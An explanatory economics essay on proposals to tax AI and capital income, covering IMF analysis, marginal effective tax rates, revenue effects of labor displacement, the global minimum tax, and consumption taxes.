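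Many of the 2026 proposals no longer try to single out AI that replaces workers. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, lists options for American governments, including taxes on data centers' electricity, tariffs on AI chips and a tax on AI companies' revenue. McElroy (2026), in *Tax on AI tokens could fill UK fiscal slump*, covers a think tank's proposal that Britain tax tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. AI companies often charge by the token. Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026), in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, want a tax to secure the public's standing "as a co-owner of AI", an argument about who should share in the gains that doesn't depend on job losses. By late October there were enough proposals for Brookings to publish a review of them, *Taxing artificial intelligence* (Patel and Mathur, 2026).

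A token tax would not cover a company that downloads a free model and runs it on its own servers. A chip tax would cover that company, but not one that rents computing power abroad.

The best argument for taxing the use of AI is about revenue, and it is strongest in countries that import the technology. When a Portuguese insurer replaces clerks with American software, Portugal loses taxes on their wages, while much of the income from the software goes abroad. Adrian Brown, head of the Windfall Trust, estimated the revenue loss at the IMF's annual meetings in October 2026, according to Bangkokbiznews' *IMF ถกภาษีเอไอ หวั่นแรงงานถูกแทนที่ทำรายได้รัฐหด กำไรบิ๊กเทคกระจุกตัวไม่กี่ประเทศ* (2026). If AI displaced 30 percent of workers in rich countries over ten years, government revenue would fall by 3 to 4 percent, or by about 8 percent once profits that move abroad are included. The 30 percent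 is an assumption, not a forecast. Taxes on profits may also collect little from AI developers. Ramzanali points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they make no profit, whereas a tax on use would raise money from their sales immediately.

A tax on computing power, however, raises the price of every use of AI, including in hospitals and laboratories, and so delays the gains in productivity and wages. Hebous and Klemm (2026), in *Can Siri and Alexa Pay Taxes?*, would instead tax "digital-era rents", meaning profits beyond what a company needs to make its investment worthwhile. A well-designed tax on these profits need not discourage anyone from using AI. This is the better policy for a country where the profitable companies are based, mostly the United States, where chipmakers and data center owners earn large profits even while AI developers lose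 money. A country that only buys AI can tax few of these profits unless governments agree to share the right to tax them. For that country, a modest tax on AI use is a defensible second choice for raising revenue, but a poor way to save jobs.

The IMF has discussed these ideas without adopting them. It hosted a scenario exercise in December 2025 and described it in *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). InternetUA's *МВФ назвав несподівану загрозу штучного інтелекту для економіки* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report on an IMF simulation held in late 2025. The article lists taxes on AI use or computing power among the possible remedies for lost revenue, along with higher taxes on wealth and consumption.

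Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, called AI's effect a "slow-moving tsunami" in October 2026 (The Irish Times, *‘A slow-moving tsunami’*, 2026). Three days later, she wrote that tax systems should not excessively favor or impede automation, which is close to the production-efficiency view. In November, *IMF Wants Tax Systems Ready for AI Age* (Mann, 2026) reported that the IMF was still not proposing a tax on AI.

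That position suits present conditions. Georgieva saw "no apparent impact on the job market" so far, although she cited a fall of about 10 percent in employers' demand for workers in highly exposed occupations in Asia and the Pacific. The note's simulation also weighs against the tax while disruption stays limited. It supports the tax only if disruption is severe, and by then a government would have little time to define the tax base, set a rate and choose an end date. The note's advice to design unconditional payments early would suit a temporary automation tax too, since drafting the tax doesn't commit a government to adopting it.

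## Tax data on automation incentives, capital income and the tax base

Brollo and colleagues base their proposed changes to existing taxes on evidence from tax codes and tax receipts. This evidence shows how governments tax, but it does not directly measure how tax rules affect jobs.

### How a deduction changes the decision to buy

The marginal effective tax rate (METR) applies to an investment that just breaks even. Suppose an insurer buys $1,000 of software that loses 20 percent of its value a year, and its shareholders require a 5 percent return. Without tax, the software has to bring in $250 in its first year: $200 to cover the lost value and $50 for the shareholders.

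If profits are taxed at 25 percent and the insurer deducts the cost in equal parts over five years, each $200 deduction saves it $50 in tax. At 5 percent interest, those savings are worth about $216 today, which lowers the cost of the software to about $784. The insurer now needs about $261 in the first year to break even after tax, which gives a pretax return of 6.1 percent. Shareholders get 5 percent and the other 1.1 points go to tax, so the METR is about 18 percent.

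If the insurer can deduct the whole cost at once, it saves $250 in tax and the software costs it $750. It breaks even at $250 a year, the same as without tax, so the METR is zero. The government in effect pays a quarter of the price and receives a quarter of the earnings, so it still collects substantial revenue from software that earns well above the break-even amount.

Like a small automation tax, a difference of this size affects only purchases that save the company very little.

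Brollo and colleagues calculate METRs for investments that shareholders finance. Borrowing lowers the rate further because companies can usually deduct interest too. A company that borrows the full price of an investment and deducts that price immediately can end up with a subsidy. The effect of borrowing matters more now than in 2024. Georgieva reports that the share of investment-grade bonds issued by hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centers, has risen from less than 1 percent to 10 percent in two years.

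### Which way tax systems lean

To find out whether tax systems favor automation, Brollo and colleagues compare the marginal effective tax rate (METR) on each asset with the METR on buildings, which generally make workers more productive. Studies of rich countries find that software tends to replace labor. Computers help highly skilled workers and replace less skilled ones.

Nearly all of the 34 countries with data on acquired patents and trademarks tax them more lightly than buildings, probably to encourage innovation. The data on software and computers cover many more countries, most of which tax these assets more heavily than buildings. This is especially common in developing economies. The exceptions, which tax them more lightly, include the United States, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Singapore and Hong Kong.

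Tax codes in most countries do not push companies to automate, although those in some of the largest economies do. The trend is toward lighter taxation of software and computers. Among countries that changed their rules between 2017 and 2022, the median country made its tax treatment of software about 0.8 percentage points more generous relative to buildings, and its treatment of computers about 3 points more generous.

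The note's advice is to reconsider rules that favor or penalize these assets. As Brollo and colleagues acknowledge, one asset class can include both tools that replace workers and tools that help them, which is also a problem for a tax on AI. The problem is less serious for the note's advice, because a government can end special treatment for software without deciding which programs replace people. This is a reason to tax all assets alike, but not to use depreciation rules to protect jobs.

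Brollo and colleagues noted that the full first-year deduction in the United States, which dates from a 2017 tax law, would expire by 2026. In July 2025 Congress instead made it permanent in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, so companies can again deduct the whole cost of equipment and off-the-shelf software in the first year. The law gives new factories similar treatment for a limited period, but companies still deduct the cost of an office building over 39 years.

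IMF research has also become more favorable to immediate deductions. *IMF research shows better tax system design can raise revenue* (Lawder, 2026) summarizes the October 2026 *Fiscal Monitor*, the IMF's regular report on public finances, which estimates that typical corporate taxes raise the cost of capital by 15 to 20 percent. In the insurer's case, deducting over five years raised it by 22 percent. Letting companies deduct investment at once, while still taxing unusually high profits, could increase the long-run capital stock by 6.4 percent in advanced economies and 8.2 percent in low-income ones, and raise GDP by 2.1 to 2.7 percent.

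This is compatible with the 2024 note if the deduction covers buildings as well as software, since the METR is then zero for both. But it also makes every machine cheaper relative to a worker. A finance ministry that expects mild disruption should probably accept that in exchange for the extra investment, while one that expects mass layoffs has more reason to equalize the METRs by withdrawing the break for software instead.

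### What governments collect from work and from capital

Unlike METRs, which measure the tax on an additional investment, average tax rates measure what governments actually collect as a share of income. Brollo and colleagues calculate the average rate on capital as corporate taxes plus personal taxes on capital, divided by total capital income. The average rate on labor is personal taxes on wages plus social security contributions, divided by total labor income.

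In advanced economies, labor and capital were taxed at about the same rate in the early 1980s. By 2018 the rate on labor was almost 10 percentage points higher. In the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and Canada, the rate on capital fell significantly. In France and Italy it was fairly stable, and the gap grew mainly because taxes on labor rose. Developing economies generally tax capital more than labor, because their income taxes reach few workers and they depend more on corporate tax.

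The gap is real but somewhat overstated. The calculation leaves out property and wealth taxes, which fall on owners of capital. It also counts all social security contributions as tax, although many workers get pensions and benefits in return. And the series ends in 2018, when taxes on personal capital income had begun to recover slightly, perhaps because governments were sharing more information about bank accounts.

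### What happens to revenue when wages become profits

The revenue loss from one displaced clerk can be scaled up to a whole economy. Suppose national income is 100, with 60 going to labor and taxed at 35 percent, and 40 going to capital and taxed at 25 percent. These rates are invented, but the 10-point gap matches the one above. Revenue is 21 from labor and 10 from capital, for a total of 31. If 5 points of income shift from labor to capital, revenue falls by 0.5 to 30.5, because the loss equals the size of the shift times the gap between the rates.

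That loss is small, and economic growth of about 1.6 percent would restore it. The note's milder simulation has the same 5-point fall in the labor share, with output up 17 percent. At these rates, revenue would rise to almost 36. The budget is in trouble only if something else goes wrong too:

| Situation after the 5-point shift | Revenue | Revenue needed | Growth that closes the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
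| Nothing else changes | 30.5 | 31 | 1.6% |
| Support for displaced workers costs 1 more | 30.5 | 32 | 4.9% |
| Companies book the extra profit abroad | 29.25 | 31 | 6.0% |
| Both | 29.25 | 32 | 9.4% |

Georgieva estimates that AI could raise global growth by around half a percentage point a year over the next decade, or about 5 percent in total. On these numbers, that would just cover the extra benefits, but not the loss from profits that leave the country. The budget therefore depends more on where the profits end up than on the fall in the labor share itself.

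Growth also helps less than it appears to in the table. Teachers' pay and public pensions tend to rise with wages in the rest of the economy, so a government usually needs more money as the economy grows. If it needs the same share of national income as before, its shortfall stays at 0.5 percent of national income however fast the economy grows.

The timing of AI's effects can also strain public budgets. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the IMF's April 2026 account of its scenario exercise, compares uneven adoption of AI with a much faster spread over five years, in which more of the layoffs come early. In both scenarios, governments may collect less from labor while spending more on social support. Funding unemployment insurance through payroll contributions makes this worse, because layoffs reduce contributions just as claims rise. Participants also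 discussed how tasks that machines can't do and shortages of electricity could hold back growth. If investors expect an AI boom, interest rates could rise before the gains arrive, which would hurt governments with large debts.

Many governments start from a weak position. In the IMF's *Fiscal Monitor Report Annual Meetings, 2026* (2026), Rodrigo Valdes, who heads the Fiscal Affairs Department, calls debt "very high and increasing". Georgieva warned the same week that AI could "erode the tax base" and urged governments to reexamine their medium-term budget plans with AI in mind. The invented example suggests she is right, but it isn't grounds for assuming that AI will shrink revenue everywhere.

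Some wages become profits without automation. A self-employed consultant who earns $100,000 would owe $35,000 at the labor rate above. If she set up a company, paid herself $40,000 and took the rest as profit, she would owe $29,000, or $6,000 less for the same work. Brollo and colleagues want governments to tax capital and labor at similar rates partly to remove this incentive. Similar rates would also remove the loss in the first row of the table, whatever happened to the labor share.

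### Did corporate tax cuts reduce the labor share?

The case for taxing profits more would be stronger if doing so also kept more income in wages. Lower corporate taxes can encourage companies to replace workers, but they can also help companies buy equipment that makes workers more productive and raises their pay. They also encourage people to relabel labor income as profit, as the consultant did, which lowers the reported labor share but not the actual one.

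Brollo and colleagues test the overall effect with a regression covering 42 advanced and emerging economies. It controls for fixed differences between countries, for changes common to all countries in a given year, and for factors such as trade and the price of capital. A box in the main text reports a significant positive link between the corporate tax rate and the labor share across these economies. The annex does not support that:

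| Sample | Change in labor share per 1-point rise in corporate tax rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All 42 economies | 0.02 points | 0.02 |
| Advanced economies | 0.10 points | 0.06 |
| Emerging and developing economies | −0.01 points | 0.03 |

Only the result for advanced economies is statistically significant, and only at the loose 10 percent level. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.22, so the data are consistent with no effect.

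The note uses this estimate to calculate that tax changes between 2005 and 2018 lowered the labor share in advanced economies by 0.58 percentage points. About a third of that decline comes from higher top rates of personal income tax, not from lower corporate taxes. The regression also holds hourly labor income constant, although wages are one of the main ways a corporate tax cut could affect the labor share. This evidence is too weak to show that raising corporate taxes would protect wages, so the case for taxing capital more has to rest on revenue and inequality.

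### How to tax capital more

The data for the inequality argument are better. In European countries, the top tenth by labor income receive 20 to 30 percent of all labor income, while the top tenth by capital income receive 60 to 95 percent of all capital income. Brollo and colleagues propose four ways to tax capital income more.

**Corporate income tax** applies to profits before they reach shareholders, but companies can avoid it by moving profits to low-tax countries. A chapter of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), covered in Anadolu Agency's *IMF warns debt-financed tax cuts increase global interest rates*, reports that multinationals account for more than 20 percent of world GDP and describes how they move profits and investment to reduce their tax. AI makes this easier because a company can transfer the rights to a model without moving a factory.

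The note relies on the global minimum tax to limit such competition. If a large multinational pays less than 15 percent in one country, other countries can collect the difference. But in January 2026 the countries negotiating the tax agreed to exempt companies with American parents from these cross-border top-ups, on the grounds that the United States has minimum taxes of its own. A country can still charge American companies a 15 percent minimum on profits they book there. For example, Ireland can top up the tax on an American software company's Irish profits, but Germany can't collect a top-up on profits the same company books in a tax haven. Since most leading AI companies are American, the minimum tax is now much less useful for limiting this competition.

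If a company invests $100 million, needs $5 million a year to satisfy its investors and earns $30 million, an excess profits tax applies to the remaining $25 million. Brollo and colleagues would apply the tax to all industries, so governments wouldn't need to define an AI company. They also want countries to coordinate, because these profits are easy to move across borders.

**Capital gains.** Most countries tax a gain only when the owner sells, so owners can put off the tax for decades. In the United States, they can avoid it by holding the asset until death. If a founder dies holding shares that have grown from $1 million to $10 million, and her heirs sell them immediately, nobody pays income tax on the $9 million gain. Ending that exemption would not require an international agreement, so it is one of the more practical proposals on the list.

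**Enforcement.** Governments now automatically exchange information about foreign bank accounts, and AI could help them find fraud in it. Lawder reports that countries with fairly strong tax administration (the 67th percentile) collect 1.7 percent of GDP more in tax than countries with fairly weak administration (the 33rd). Administration may not explain all of that difference, but the difference is more than three times the loss in the first row of the revenue table.

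Governments have so far shown little willingness to raise taxes. DevelopmentAid's *Governments advance tax reforms in 2025 as fiscal pressures mount* (2026) reports on an OECD review of 92 jurisdictions, which found that reforms in 2025 supported growth and investment but raised revenue only modestly.

### Credits for workers and employers

Governments could also narrow the gap by taxing work less. Brollo and colleagues consider a general cut too expensive and instead suggest tax credits for low earners, like the US Earned Income Tax Credit, or for employers who create jobs.

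A credit paid to workers can save jobs only if it also lowers the cost of employing them. Suppose a worker earning $15 an hour gets a credit worth $3 an hour. If the credit leads more people to look for work and the wage falls to $14, she takes home $17 an hour and her employer saves $1. A larger fall in the wage would protect more jobs but help the worker less.

The American credit also poorly suits workers in the jobs most exposed to AI. A childless claims clerk on $4,000 a month earns too much to qualify, and the credit generally excludes childless workers under 25, the group with the clearest employment gap. A hiring credit would suit them better, but companies can relabel existing positions as new ones to claim it, as some American employers have done.

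### The case for taxing consumption instead

Economists long had a strong argument against taxing capital income at all. Work by Atkinson and Stiglitz in the 1970s, and by Judd and Chamley in the 1980s, found that under certain conditions the best rate is zero. One reason is that the tax's effect compounds. At a 5 percent return, $100 grows to about $432 in 30 years. A 25 percent tax on each year's return cuts this to about $302, so the saver loses 30 percent of what she could have spent, compared with about 1 percent over a single year. The tax can also reduce investment, which lowers wages.

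Brollo and colleagues side with newer research that finds those conditions unrealistic and supports a positive tax rate on capital income. One practical reason is that a zero rate would encourage consultants to incorporate and relabel their earnings as capital income. Another is that capital income includes monopoly profits, which can be taxed without necessarily discouraging saving. If AI produces more of these profits, it strengthens the case for taxing them, but not the case for taxing ordinary returns on savings.

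Korinek and Lockwood would rely first on consumption taxes as AI displaces labor. A tax on spending applies whether the money came from wages or dividends, and it doesn't penalize people for saving. Governments would need to tax AI systems directly only later, if those systems absorb a growing share of the economy's resources.

One weakness of this approach is that consumer spending can fall by more than income tax revenue when income shifts to capital. In the earlier example, suppose workers spend 90 percent of their pretax income and owners of capital spend 50 percent. When 5 points of income shift to capital, total spending falls from 74 to 72. That is a drop of 2.7 percent, compared with 1.6 percent for income tax revenue. The government can tax the owners' savings when they eventually spend them, but it has to support displaced workers now. Consumption taxes also take a larger share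 of income from people who spend most of what they earn.

Value-added taxes are still worth improving. Lawder reports that limiting exemptions and fully crediting the tax that businesses pay on their purchases could bring gains averaging 0.26 percent of GDP. Brollo and colleagues suggest that AI might eventually allow value-added tax rates to depend on the buyer's income, which would answer the fairness objection, but no government could rely on that yet. For now, a broad consumption tax is a good way to raise steady revenue, while taxes on excess profits and capital gains better target the people who stand to gain most from AI.
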